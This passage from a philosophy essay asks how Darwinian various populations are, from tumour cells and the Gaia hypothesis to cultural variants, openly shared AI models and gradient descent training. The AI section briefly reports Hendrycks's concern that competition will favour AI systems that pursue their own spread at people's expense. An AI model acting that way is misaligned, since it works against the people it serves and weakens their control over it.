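| Aspen, new stem from old roots | Low: starts from many cells | Low: many parts of the roots can sprout | Middling: stems share roots but can survive apart |
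| Buffalo herd | Low: starts as a group of animals | Low: many members breed | Low: members can leave |

On these scores, the bottleneck separates the first three from the other two, since an oak's G is no higher than an aspen's. An aspen that grows from seed also starts as one cell, so its place in the space depends on whether we mean seedlings or stems.

### How bodies de-Darwinize their cells

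High G and I make a population of bodies more Darwinian, but they also de-Darwinize the cells inside those bodies, moving them away from the paradigm region.

Among single-celled organisms, a cell that divides faster leaves more descendants. In an animal embryo, one cell may lie where its descendants will form eggs or sperm, while a genetically identical cell lies where its descendants will form muscle. Only the first can contribute to the next generation of animals. Because this difference depends on location, S is low even though the cells copy their DNA as faithfully as ever. A mutation that makes a muscle cell divide faster has no lasting effect, and the same is true of mutations in a worker ant's cells.

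Location also matters within a lifetime, because neighbouring cells send a cell signals, control its nutrients and interfere with it if it behaves abnormally. Stencel (2026) adds in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* that the cells of a complex animal cannot leave it. A cat's nerve cell cannot live on its own as a bacterium can, and skin and immune defences keep it from joining another cat, so it can succeed only if its own cat does. Most body cells succeed indirectly, by helping close relatives in the germ line.

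These controls work very well. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, point out that people get cancer less than once in a lifetime on average, although the body has trillions of cells that could become cancerous. Some controls operate inside the cell and stop it from dividing, or destroy it if it divides abnormally. Others are signals that keep the cell in its proper surroundings.

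### Whether cancer reverses the process

Godfrey-Smith treats cancer as a return of Darwinian processes among cells, but doesn't examine it in detail. Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, does. He accepts that selection occurs in tumours, where some cell lineages spread and others die out, and asks what it can produce. He compares tumour cells with healthy ones on six dimensions, and treats myeloid leukaemia and melanoma as opposite extremes:

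| Cells | H | V | C | I | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy body cells | +++ | − | ++ | ++ | ++ | − − |
| Myeloid leukaemia | ++ | + | + | + | ++ | − |
| Melanoma | + | ++ | + | + | − | + |

A paradigm population would have three pluses for H, C and S.

Tumour cells mutate often, which raises variation (V) and lowers the fidelity of heredity (H). The least stable tumours are usually the most aggressive, so errors do not seem to overwhelm them. Germain suspects that continuity (C), the extent to which small changes in a cell have small effects on its fitness, is lower than in healthy cells, because normal cell types have evolved to withstand small disturbances and there has been no selection to make cancerous states do the same.

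Integration remains considerable. For example, tumour cells can induce the body to grow new blood vessels, but each vessel supplies a whole region of the tumour, so a cell that helps to attract one gains little over the neighbours it competes with.

The score for G depends on how closely a cancer fits the cancer stem cell model, in which only a few cells, the stem cells, can renew themselves indefinitely. These cells divide rarely, and usually produce one copy of themselves and one cell whose descendants multiply quickly but soon stop. The stem cells therefore reproduce too slowly to evolve much, and their more numerous descendants stop dividing too soon. Myeloid leukaemia fits the model well, but melanoma fits it badly.

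S is higher in tumours than in healthy tissue, because tumour cells can grow without the usual signals, but a cell's surroundings still matter. Some cancer cells stop behaving as cancer when researchers inject them into an embryo. In some tissues, the surroundings may turn an ordinary tumour cell into a stem cell, in which case its success depends on where it happened to be.

Germain concludes that tumour cells are a minimal Darwinian population but not a paradigm one, although some cancers come closer than others. He also argues that the existing wiring of healthy cells better explains the best candidates for adaptations in tumour cells, which are not accumulations of many small changes.

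He describes cancer cells as more Darwinian than healthy cells, but his table supports this only if some dimensions count for more than others. Melanoma scores higher on V and S and has lower G and I, while healthy cells score higher on H and C. Here too, the dimensions give only a partial order.

Lean and Plutynski reply in *The evolution of failure* that selection acts on cancer at several levels, and that whether a cancer is a paradigm population depends on the scale of analysis and the selective scenario. They agree that cancer is partly a by-product, since its cells exploit signalling pathways that evolved because they help the body. Bertolaso and Dieli are closer to Germain on the early stages. They suggest that a single mutation may give a cell no net advantage, because other pathways suppress the extra growth. But they acknowledge evidence that selection favours some cancer mutations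 even in normal tissue. Selection may matter more later, once there are many cells for it to act on.

*Metastasis as supra-cellular selection?*, a further reply, discusses tumours that spread to other organs, the case where the question of scale is clearest. If whole tumours are the individuals, a new tumour that grows from one cell has a high B. But tumours in one patient are few, can have only a few generations, and normally die with the patient, so there is little time for complex adaptations to accumulate. Transmissible cancers, which Germain excludes, are not limited in this way because their cells outlive the host.

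### Selection by persistence alone

Tumour cells reproduce, but some things only last for different lengths of time. Of 1,000 crystals that each have a 90% chance of surviving any given year, about 349 will be left after ten years, while of 1,000 with a 50% chance, about one will be. The durable kind goes from half the population to nearly all of it, and the difference in survival gives us a distribution explanation of that change. But no new crystals have appeared, either of the existing kinds or of a new one.

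Dennett thinks differences in persistence nevertheless helped make replication possible. Before anything could copy itself, some chemical cycles and primitive membranes lasted longer or grew more than others. These gave new features a setting stable enough to develop in, and made some very improbable combinations more likely. He compares this with a university, where students come and go while the student body keeps some characteristics and changes others.

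Godfrey-Smith grants that a thing that lasts has time to turn into something else, but he thinks reproduction has a stronger link to novelty. His view is disputed, though the earlier example of an adaptation that needs two mutations supports it. A carrier of the first mutation gains chances to acquire the second in proportion to how long it lasts, so one that lasts 100 times as long as its rivals but never reproduces has 100 times as many chances. If it instead reproduces and its descendants double 20 times, there are about a million carriers, each with its own chances.

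This argument assumes that a durable thing cannot become more common. In chemistry it can, because new molecules of the same kind keep forming. *From episodes to populations* (Adler 2026) uses this fact to build a model called Stability-Driven Assembly. At each step, the model removes expired patterns and replenishes the basic elements. It then draws pairs of patterns at random, joins them, and gives each product a lifetime that depends on its stability. According to *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), removing expired patterns and assigning lifetimes by stability are the only additions to purely random assembly.

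In Adler's example, the elements are A and B. The compound AB lasts 10 steps, ABAB lasts 50, and every other compound breaks up at once. ABs accumulate, so two of them are more likely to meet and form ABAB. If ABs go from 1% of the population to 10%, the chance that two random draws are both AB rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Once formed, ABAB lasts five times as long as AB, so it accumulates too, although nothing in the model specifies it as a goal.

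Adler claims that the model meets Lewontin's three conditions. Variation comes from random joining, and selection comes from unequal lifetimes. Heredity is replaced by "structural recurrence", in which the same pattern forms repeatedly without descending from earlier instances.

That last substitution is doubtful. If we removed every AB from the mixture, new ones would form from A and B as before, so the old ABs were not their parents. Kauffman's droplets are different, because a droplet that loses its set of molecules stops making more of them. ABAB does depend on earlier ABs, but only as parts. At least in this simple example, the population has variation and unequal persistence but no heredity in the classical sense, which makes it marginal.

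The model still supports Dennett's view, because the accumulation of ABs makes a new kind of thing more likely to arise, which is how Godfrey-Smith says selection contributes to origins. So far, however, this support comes from simulations. *How Information Evolves* (2026) acknowledges that the stability rules are rough, that the model assumes perfect mixing and leaves out the solvent, and that experiments in real reactors remain to be done.

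### The Darwinized Gaia hypothesis

The crystals and compounds form populations, but defenders of a revised Gaia hypothesis apply selection to a single thing, the whole of life on Earth. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in 1974 that life keeps the planet habitable by regulating its environment. Evolutionary biologists objected that the biosphere has no rivals, parents or offspring, so natural selection could not have given it mechanisms for doing this. Organisms may help to keep Earth habitable, but only as a by-product of what they do for themselves.

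Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, examine recent attempts to answer this objection. They accept more of the revised hypothesis than its older critics did. In their view, a by-product at one level can have a function at a higher level if selection also acts at that higher level. If grey squirrels replace red ones because each grey squirrel forages better, selection among individuals explains why the grey species survives, without any separate selection among species. But if asexual species die out because they lack the variation to cope with sudden change, selection is acting on species.

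Hermida and Okasha also accept that selection can work through persistence alone. The biologist Ford Doolittle imagines potentially immortal things that never reproduce or compete, some of which acquire changes that help them survive. These will make up a growing share of the survivors. Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", but Hermida and Okasha count it as genuine. Such selection can explain why a trait persists or becomes common, but not how the trait arose.

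They object that Doolittle extends this reasoning to a population of one. A change that helps a thing survive counts as an adaptation because selection has made or kept it common among several such things, and a population of one has no alternatives for selection to act on.

One response is to look for a population that selection could act on. Doolittle suggests the chemical cycles that pass elements such as nitrogen between organisms and their surroundings, since a cycle can continue while the species that carry it out are replaced. But it is hard to say whether two cycles compete or belong to one system, and the Gaia hypothesis requires all of them to form a single unit. Early Earth may have had several independent forms of life, but all except ours would have died out long before most of the features that Gaia is meant to explain appeared. Biospheres on many planets could form a population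 too. Selection among them might explain why durable biospheres are common in the universe, but not how Earth's became durable.

Timothy Lenton and his colleagues suggest a different mechanism, sequential selection. They took the idea from the homeostat, a device built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that rewired itself at random whenever one of its variables left a set range, until it found a stable arrangement. Life might similarly damage its environment until it nearly dies out, then recover in a new arrangement, and repeat this until an arrangement lasts. Nothing ensures a new arrangement will be better than the last. Arthur and Nicholson add a form of memory, in which later recoveries start from a greater variety of organisms and so have a better chance of finding a lasting arrangement.

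Hermida and Okasha find the mechanism plausible but deny that it is Darwinian. A system that tries one arrangement after another will tend to spend more time in stable ones, but this doesn't mean that they were selected from a set of rivals.

In practice, we also cannot distinguish selection from drift by observing a single lineage. It might acquire a change that improves its chances of survival and then survive by luck. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads on its only toss, we cannot tell whether the bias was responsible. Observing many lineages could show the difference.

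### A test for any single changing system

Hermida and Okasha propose that a process is Darwinian only if the explanation it provides is variational and not transformational. They illustrate the difference with the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a class in which all the children are good at music. If they have had years of lessons, the explanation is transformational, because the lessons explain why each child is good at music rather than not. If the school admits only children who pass a music exam, the explanation is variational, because the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, without making any child more musical.

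An explanation is not transformational just because the population has only one member left. Selection could explain why the last dodo was flightless, because there had been other birds and it was the one that remained. Sequential selection, by contrast, explains why life on Earth, a single lineage, has stabilising cycles that it might have lacked. This explanation is transformational because it explains a change in one individual.

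Applying the test to any single changing system, such as a biosphere, a company or one neural network in training, requires identifying the system, the feature to be explained and the alternatives that were not realized. The explanation is variational if those alternatives were other individuals that could have been there in the system's place, and transformational if they were other states that the same individual could have been in.

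The Price equation gives the same result. If a single thing persists, we can treat it as its own successor, with a fitness of 1. The covariance between fitness and any trait is then zero, because the population has only one member, and all change in the trait falls under E(wΔz). For the dodo, we can start the calculation when there were many birds, so the covariance need not be zero.

Whether change is variational or transformational depends on the level we choose. While an animal fights an infection, selection among its antibody-producing cells is variational, but the animal itself is transformed. Selection among species could likewise transform a biosphere without any selection among biospheres.

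Whether sequential selection passes the test also depends on what counts as the same individual. If a near-extinction ended one biosphere and began another, the two would be different individuals, and sequential selection might pass. Hermida and Okasha treat life on Earth as one lineage, which is reasonable because the survivors of each collapse are the ancestors of what follows. For a company that goes bankrupt and reopens with new owners and half its staff, the test gives no clear answer until we decide whether it is still the same company.

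## Cultural evolution and copied artefacts

In cultural evolution, it is also unclear what counts as one individual. When a method of storing grain spreads through a region, the evolving population could be the farmers, their villages or the methods. How Darwinian the process is depends on which of these we choose, because each reproduces differently.

### People or ideas as the population

One option is to treat people as the Darwinian individuals and culture as something their children inherit. If parents who store grain well raise more children and teach them the method, good storage spreads just as tallness spread in the meadow. Villages can also be the individuals, if successful ones start new villages with the same customs. But a new village, like a new buffalo herd, starts with many members, and some may come from elsewhere, so its parentage can be unclear.

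The other option is to treat the storage methods as the individuals. A method then reproduces whenever somebody learns it from somebody else. Dawkins took this option in 1976 when he coined "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind. He treated memes as replicators, but *Darwinism and cultural change* (Godfrey-Smith 2012) requires only that cultural variants be related as parent and offspring.

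Counting people and counting vocations can give opposite answers about fitness. A celibate priest who trains ten novices has no children, so his fitness is 0, but his vocation has ten offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that when people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who have it.

### Ideas with and without parents

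Whether an idea has identifiable parents depends on how people learn. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book compares several rules a learner might follow. Suppose four of a young farmer's five neighbours sow early, while the fifth sows late and has the best harvest.

If the farmer imitates the most successful neighbour, she sows late, and her practice has one clear parent. If she copies the majority, she sows early, but no single neighbour is responsible, since the majority would remain if any one neighbour moved away. If she works out the best date herself from the soil and the frosts, her practice may have no parent. Only the first rule makes the practices look like a paradigm Darwinian population.

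Averaging also spreads parentage over many people and reduces the variation (V) that selection needs. If every learner adopts the average sowing date of five randomly chosen people, the variance in dates falls to about 20% of its original value after one generation and about 4% after two. The variation soon disappears unless learners keep introducing new dates.

Sterelny thinks that culture generally lacks clear lines of parents and offspring. Moore and Tennie (2025) reply in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture* that he underestimates copying. A child may learn a word from one speaker after hearing it only once or a few times. Someone who learns a skill from several people may copy a different part from each. The skill then has several parents, but each part may have only one, much like the genes of a sexually produced animal.

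In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith names three features that make cultural change less Darwinian: comprehension, centralization and saltation, or change in large jumps. If people understand their tools well enough to improve them deliberately, design can accumulate without anyone imitating the more successful. If a government sets one sowing date for everybody, few variants are left to compete. A centralized society can still learn by trial and error, but Godfrey-Smith compares it to a single learning agent, so its change is transformational by the test for single changing systems.

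### Dennett's case for words

Dennett suggests that even the songs on the hit parade may form a Darwinian population. But he considers words the best candidates for memes, as he explains in *The Cultural Evolution of Words and Other Thinking Tools* (2009). Speakers of a language recognise a small set of distinct sounds, so a child who hears "dog" in a deep voice and then in a hoarse one hears the same three sounds. She pronounces the word in her own voice, so she does not pass on the hoarseness.

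This sorting prevents errors from accumulating. Suppose each learner's version of a sound differs from the model's by a random error of typically 1 unit. After 100 learners, the errors typically add up to 10 units. But if the language's sounds are 10 units apart and every learner shifts what she hears to the nearest one, an error is corrected unless it exceeds 5 units. If errors are normally distributed, one that large occurs about once in 1.7 million copies.

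Dennett's argument is strong for the sounds of words but much weaker for their meanings. A child can hear the word "dog", but she has to work out whether it covers all dogs, only terriers, or cats as well.

### Cultural attraction

The example of the child and the dog comes from *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), in which Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber propose their own graded scheme, adapted from a diagram by Godfrey-Smith. The widest of its four nested classes contains every population of items whose types can change in frequency. The second contains populations whose present frequencies largely depend on earlier ones, the third those that undergo selection, and the fourth those in which replication secures the heredity. Claidière and his colleagues argue that much of culture belongs in the second class but not the third.

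Their reason is that people reconstruct what they learn as well as preserving it. A student copying a misspelt word from the board may correct it. If many people change what they receive in the same direction, their versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors. For example, children learn "red" from different samples, but similar colour vision leads them to similar ideas of a typical red, so the word's meaning stays stable even though no child copies it accurately.

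They represent attraction with a matrix that lists, for one item of each type, how many items of every type result from it in the next step. Their example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". "Day-ta" fits the sound patterns of English better, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", and the reverse is rare.

| One utterance of | leads to "dar-ta" | leads to "day-ta" |
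|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

If there are a utterances of "dar-ta" and b of "day-ta", the next step has 5a + 0.1b utterances of "dar-ta" and 4a + 5b of "day-ta". If one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta" at the start, its share rises to about 44% after one step and 61% after two. The shares stop changing when (b/a)² = 4/0.1, so b/a is about 6.3 and "day-ta" settles at 86%.

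Each pronunciation produces five more of its own kind, so a model that used only the diagonal of the matrix would predict no change. The Price equation predicts that "day-ta" will spread, even though selection works against it. If we treat every resulting utterance as an offspring, "dar-ta" has nine offspring and "day-ta" only 5.1. Let z be 1 for "day-ta" and 0 for "dar-ta", and suppose the two are equally common. The covariance of fitness and trait, which measures selection, is −0.975. The expected fitness-weighted change between parent and offspring, which comes from how people change what they hear, is 1.95. Their sum is 0.975, and dividing by the mean fitness of 7.05 gives a rise of about 14 percentage points in the frequency of "day-ta".

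Selection is a special case in this scheme. Suppose each "dar-ta" led to four of its own kind, each "day-ta" led to five of its own kind, and either form led to the other only very rarely. "Day-ta" would then grow from half the population to about 90% in ten steps, purely by reproducing faster.

### Languages passed down a chain

In a transmission-chain experiment, each participant learns from the previous participant's output. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used this method with made-up languages. They gave random names to 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first participant studied the names of 14 pictures and then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language for the second participant, who again studied only 14, and so on for ten participants in each of four chains.

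As the chains went on, the languages became easier to learn and participants made fewer mistakes. The languages also lost most of their words. In one chain, five words eventually covered all 27 pictures, and every picture that moved horizontally was called *tuge*.

Attraction explains part of this. A participant who has to name an unfamiliar picture extends a pattern from the names she has studied, and people tend to see similar patterns. But the words were also under selection. A word that names only one picture has a 13 in 27 chance, or about 48%, of being left out of the 14 pictures that the next person studies. For a word that covers nine pictures, the chance is about one in 6,600. So broad words survive the bottleneck far better than narrow ones, even if learners copy both equally well.

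The first experiment produced languages that were simple but less useful, because a language with five words cannot distinguish 27 pictures. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate names before teaching each new participant. This filter is a form of selection, and it changed what the learners' habits could produce. The languages could no longer simplify by reusing one word, and participants gradually built names from parts that stood for colour, shape and movement.

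These results also complicate H, because fidelity rose from low at the start of a chain to high by the end, although later participants had no better memories than earlier ones. The H of a population of cultural variants can therefore increase as the variants become easier for people to learn.

### The reply from cultural selection

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, the best-known defenders of cultural selection, argue that people often use tools too complex for any one person to have designed. They conclude that improvements must build up because people pass on good variants more often than bad ones. Many of the facts about cultural attraction are compatible with this argument.

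First, strong attraction can make selection easier. Henrich and Boyd modelled beliefs about the moon's colour as numbers from 0 to 1, where 0 is the belief that the colour expresses the moon's mood and 1 is the belief that it is due only to the physics of light. The extremes are attractors because they are easier to think. Learners who hear something in between shift it to one extreme, so the population soon contains two distinct types. A small difference in how readily people adopt each type can then determine which spreads. Gabora finds the example unconvincing because people's ideas usually become more complex over time.

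Second, a process that doesn't look like reproduction in detail may look like it at a coarser scale. In a folktale example from Claidière and colleagues, each remembered tale leads to six tellings, and each telling leads to 0.2 remembered tales, because listeners need to hear the tale about five times before they remember it. Tellings never produce other tellings directly, but over two steps each one leads to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, new tellings. After ten of these cycles, the tale would have about 6.2 tellings for every original one, while a rival tale with a rate of 1.1 would have about 2.6. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point in general terms, and thinks a selection model can be right about a whole culture even if it leaves out such details.

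This second reply works for the folktale, because a coarser description removes the alternation between two forms of the same tale. It does not work for "data", because a coarser description cannot remove a systematic change from one variant to another. Over two steps, one "dar-ta" still leads to 25.4 of its own kind and 40 of "day-ta".

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* also criticises the theory's scope, pointing out that attraction, as Claidière and colleagues now define it, covers every case of cultural change. Selection is one form of attraction in this sense, so evidence of attraction cannot count against selection. Claidière and colleagues accept this, and say the question is how much of the attraction in a given case comes from reproductive success.

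Attraction theorists still think the answer will often be "not much". Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that culture depends mainly on abilities such as argument and deciding whom to trust, which may not exist for the sake of faithful copying. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, use a computer model to show that transformation in a shared direction can maintain a culture by itself. The model doesn't show how many real traditions work this way. *Cultural Selection* defends explanations that combine selection and attraction, which seems right at least for the made-up languages.

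### Gabora and Steel's evolution without selection

In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, Gabora (2011) rejects cultural selection for a different reason. She argues that natural selection works only if organisms do not pass on traits they acquire during life. A rat that loses its tail still has pups with tails, but someone who hears an idea, improves it and repeats it passes on the improvement. She argues that such changes accumulate so much faster than inherited ones that they swamp the effects of selection.

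The swamping argument is about quantities, so it does not depend on her stricter claim that selection requires acquired traits to disappear. As with "data", changes made in transmission can outweigh selection without eliminating its effect. Plants evolve by natural selection even though a growing branch can pass new mutations on to its seeds.

Gabora and Mike Steel later proposed a mechanism to replace selection. In *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2021), they modelled a population of self-maintaining networks, similar to the sets of molecules in Kauffman's droplets. The networks start out identical, and none are born or die. Something in the surroundings causes one network to make a useful new product, the product spreads to all the others, and the process repeats. The whole population improves although no network outbreeds another. Gabora and Steel offered this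 as a model of both early life and culture.

Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, object that the model assumes the improvement, because every new product is beneficial. Without this assumption, the model only describes how things spread through a fixed population, and they compare it to a simple model of infection. Without selection, harmful products would spread as easily as useful ones. When they added degradation and imperfect replication to the model, it stopped accumulating adaptive changes. They also argue that networks of this kind would grow, divide and compete, which would bring ordinary selection back.

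If each of 100 new products raises performance by 1 unit, the total gain is 100 units. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it by 1 unit, the expected gain is zero, and the population will typically end up within about 10 units of where it started.

Zachar and colleagues have the stronger argument about chemistry, where nothing sorts useful products from harmful ones in advance. But people can reject an idea before telling anyone, so cultural changes need not be equally likely to help or harm. The improvement then comes from human judgement, which the model leaves out, and the dispute returns to Godfrey-Smith's question of how well people understand what they are changing.

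### AI models that people copy and modify

People can copy a trained AI model exactly because it consists mainly of a large file of numbers, its weights. Anyone with the file can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. Developers produce many different systems, which gives variation. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy, adapt and imitate them. Systems will differ in fitness because people will use and copy some more than others. Hendrycks's larger worry is that competition will favour systems that pursue their own spread at the expense of people.

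If he is right about the conditions, AI systems are a minimal Darwinian population. It does not follow that selection among them can produce new and complex adaptations, or that selection matters more than their designers' intentions. His second condition also covers several relations that Godfrey-Smith would separate. A fine-tuned copy has an obvious parent, but a model that a company trains from scratch, using lessons from its previous model, is more like the practice of the farmer who works out her own sowing date after looking at her neighbours' fields.

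The best evidence about inheritance comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and can state which model theirs is based on. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of its models and used these statements to build family trees. They measured "genetic similarity" between models using their metadata, such as licence and languages, and their model cards, the pages that describe them.

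Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, but siblings (models with the same parent) tended to be more alike than parent and child. Simple asexual reproduction would produce the reverse. If each child kept a given trait with probability 0.9, and changes went in random directions, parent and child would match on that trait 90% of the time and two siblings only about 81%.

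Siblings can match each other more often than they match their parent when many of them change in the same way. Suppose 40% of children keep their parent's licence and the other 60% all switch to the same new one. Parent and child then match 40% of the time, but two independent siblings match 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of the time. In general, the chance that two independent siblings match is the sum of the squares of each version's share among the children, which cannot exceed the largest share. So if siblings match more often than parent and child, some other version must be more common among the children than the parent's.

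Attraction would produce this pattern in a family tree. Laufer and his co-authors found such shifts from restrictive licences towards more open ones, from many languages towards English only, and from long model cards towards shorter ones based on templates. The calculation assumes that siblings change independently, but one person may publish several versions of a model with nearly the same card, which would make siblings alike without any attraction.

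The result for H depends on which meaning of fidelity we use. Copying accuracy is low for at least some of these traits. Heritability can still be well above zero, because a shift that affects all families equally preserves the differences between them, and the family resemblance suggests that many of those differences persist. Neither figure measures abilities. Someone can compress a model's weights, lose almost none of its behaviour and upload it with an entirely new card. To measure H for abilities, researchers would have to give parent and child models the same tests.

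### Where these cases fall in the space

The scores below are new and rough, and they refer to typical members of each population.

| Population | H | C | S | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages and their customs | Middling: new villages keep many customs but borrow others | Middling: some customs work only in combination | Low to middling: land and weather matter as well as customs | High where land is scarce, otherwise low |
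| Sounds of words | High: learners sort what they hear into a few distinct sounds | Low: changing one sound usually gives a different word or none | Low to middling: ease of pronunciation helps, but so does who uses the word | High between names for the same thing, near zero otherwise |
| Folktales | Middling: the plot survives better than the wording | High: a slightly altered tale is usually about as good | Middling: a memorable plot helps, but so does a good teller | Low to middling: people can know many tales |
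| Shared AI models | High for the weights of plain copies, lower for descriptions | Probably high: small changes to weights usually change behaviour slightly | Low to middling: ability matters, but so does the publisher's reputation | Low to middling: copies cost little, but users' time is limited |

The scores for α depend heavily on where we draw the borders of a population. The pronunciations "dar-ta" and "day-ta" compete for the same uses of the word "data", while the words "dog" and "Tuesday" do not compete at all. Two translation models for the same language may compete for users, but neither takes many users from an image generator.

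S is the least certain score for AI models. If two files have identical weights and a famous company publishes one of them, that file will probably have more downloads and more fine-tuned descendants, and the causes of the difference will be entirely extrinsic. Comparing the success of identical files released under different publishers' names would show how large this effect is.

Openly shared models are also likely to be more Darwinian than the flagship models of large AI companies. A few companies make the flagship models and choose most changes deliberately, and one release can differ greatly from the last, so centralization, comprehension and saltation are all fairly high. On Hugging Face, thousands of people make small changes to existing models, often without knowing in advance which will prove popular. Hendrycks's argument from Lewontin's conditions therefore applies most directly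 to shared models, although much of the concern about AI focuses on flagship ones.

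## Gradient descent

A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face has a parent model, but the training that made them different changed a single set of weights. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors. People often compare this process to natural selection, and some use the comparison to predict how AI systems will behave.

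To train a network, developers need a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. Each weight then has a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight against its slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and its loss is (x − 10)²/20. The slope is (x − 10)/10, or −1 when x is 0. With a learning rate of 1, x moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71, covering a tenth of the remaining distance to 10 each time. Large networks have billions of weights, but an algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

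Calculating the slope over all the training data would take too long, so developers use a small random batch at each step. This is called stochastic gradient descent. If the data consist of two examples, with losses of (x − 8)²/20 and (x − 12)²/20, the slopes at x = 0 are −0.8 and −1.2. A step based on one example moves x by 0.8 or 1.2. The average is 1, the same as a step based on both.

### One individual and no offspring

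Most of the dimensions have no value for gradient descent (this placement is new). There is only one set of weights, so there is nothing for it to differ from (V) and no rival whose success it could reduce (α). It has no offspring that could resemble it (H). S concerns differences in reproductive success, and there are none. These values are missing rather than zero, because an α of zero would still describe a population that reproduces, like the bacteria in surplus broth.

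C is the exception, because a loss landscape can be smooth or rugged whether or not there is a population. Gradient descent depends on smoothness because the slope is a good guide only to nearby points, and the learning rate affects how far each step goes. In the one-weight example, a rate of 21 would send x from 0 to 21, which is further from 10 than it started, and every later step would move it further away.

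Gradient descent is transformational by the test for single changing systems, because it explains why this network has the weights it does, not why this network is here instead of another. Since there is no population, it isn't even a marginal Darwinian population.

### Looking for a population

We could count each setting of the weights as a generation, with the setting at step 100 as the parent of the setting at step 101. Offspring would then closely resemble their parents. But every parent has exactly one offspring, so there are no differences in reproduction, and all the improvement falls under E(wΔz) in the Price equation, as it does for any single thing that persists. In biological terms, this would be evolution by mutation alone, with mutations reliably biased towards improvement.

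A large training run often keeps copies of the weights on many chips. Each copy calculates slopes from its own batch, and the system averages the slopes before updating every copy in the same way. The copies make up a population of many individuals, but V is zero because they are identical. Starting 1,000 separate runs from different weights would supply the variation. But if no runs were copied or removed, the population would change only because each run changed, as with Levins and Lewontin's stars.

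The other option is to treat the network's parts as the population. A weight that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has not reproduced, but the comparison to reproduction can be closer for larger parts. If each part's contribution to the output is the product of two equal weights, gradient descent increases that contribution at a rate proportional to its current size, much as bacteria multiply. When several parts can correct the same error, growth in one also leaves less error for the others to correct, which resembles competition.

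This reading gives V and α something to measure, but it requires us to count growth as reproduction, even though the same parts are there before and after. Differential growth could explain why one part came to matter more than another, which is a distribution explanation, but not where a new kind of part came from. The slope for each part also depends on the rest of the network, so S would often be low. Saying where one part ends is also at least as hard as counting genes.

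### Lande's equation

Even without a population, gradient descent has a close mathematical relative in evolutionary biology. The biologist Russell Lande's equation, as *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* presents it, gives the change in a population's mean trait over one generation:

Δz̄ = G × d(ln W̄)/dz̄

G is the heritable part of the variance in the trait, and W̄ is mean fitness. The derivative, called the selection gradient, measures how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises as the mean trait increases. The equation is related to the breeder's equation, but uses the selection gradient instead of the difference in mean trait between the selected parents and the population.

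Suppose clones copy themselves perfectly, so all the variance in their trait is heritable. The trait is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Fitness is highest at 10 and falls off along a bell curve with a squared width of 9, so an individual with trait z has fitness exp(−(z − 10)²/18). Biologists often use this curve, and *Mean fitness is maximized in small populations under stabilizing selection* averages it over a normally distributed population. The average is another bell curve, with a squared width of 9 + 1 = 10. If the population mean is a distance D from the optimum, mean fitness is proportional to exp(−D²/20).

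The negative logarithm of that expression is D²/20 plus a constant, the same function as the loss in the one-weight example. When D is 10, the selection gradient is 10/10 = 1 and the variance is 1, so the mean moves by 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 took the same first step.

After that, the two diverge. The clones furthest from the optimum leave the fewest offspring, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.9. In the next generation, the gradient is 9/9.9 and the mean moves by only 0.82, while gradient descent, whose learning rate stays the same, moves by 0.9.

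| Generation or step | Variance among clones | Clones' distance from the optimum | Gradient descent's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 8.18 | 8.10 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.74 | 3.49 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.0003 |

The table overstates how far selection can move the clones, because it assumes a perfect normal distribution, which has a few members arbitrarily far from the mean. The best of a million real clones would typically have a trait of a little under 5. Without mutation, the mean could never pass that value, but in the table it passes 5 by the tenth generation. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* cautions against assuming in advance that genotypes are normally distributed. Gradient descent is not limited to existing values, so it can move x towards 10 even if no network has ever had a weight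 above 1.

Mutation can restore the variance, which lets selection continue. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* derives a formula for how populations approach a new optimum. Its main term is proportional to both the remaining distance and the heritable variance. Another term depends on whether the trait's distribution is lopsided. Near the optimum, selection pushes the mean away from the distribution's thicker tail. A single set of weights has no distribution, so nothing in plain gradient descent corresponds to this term.

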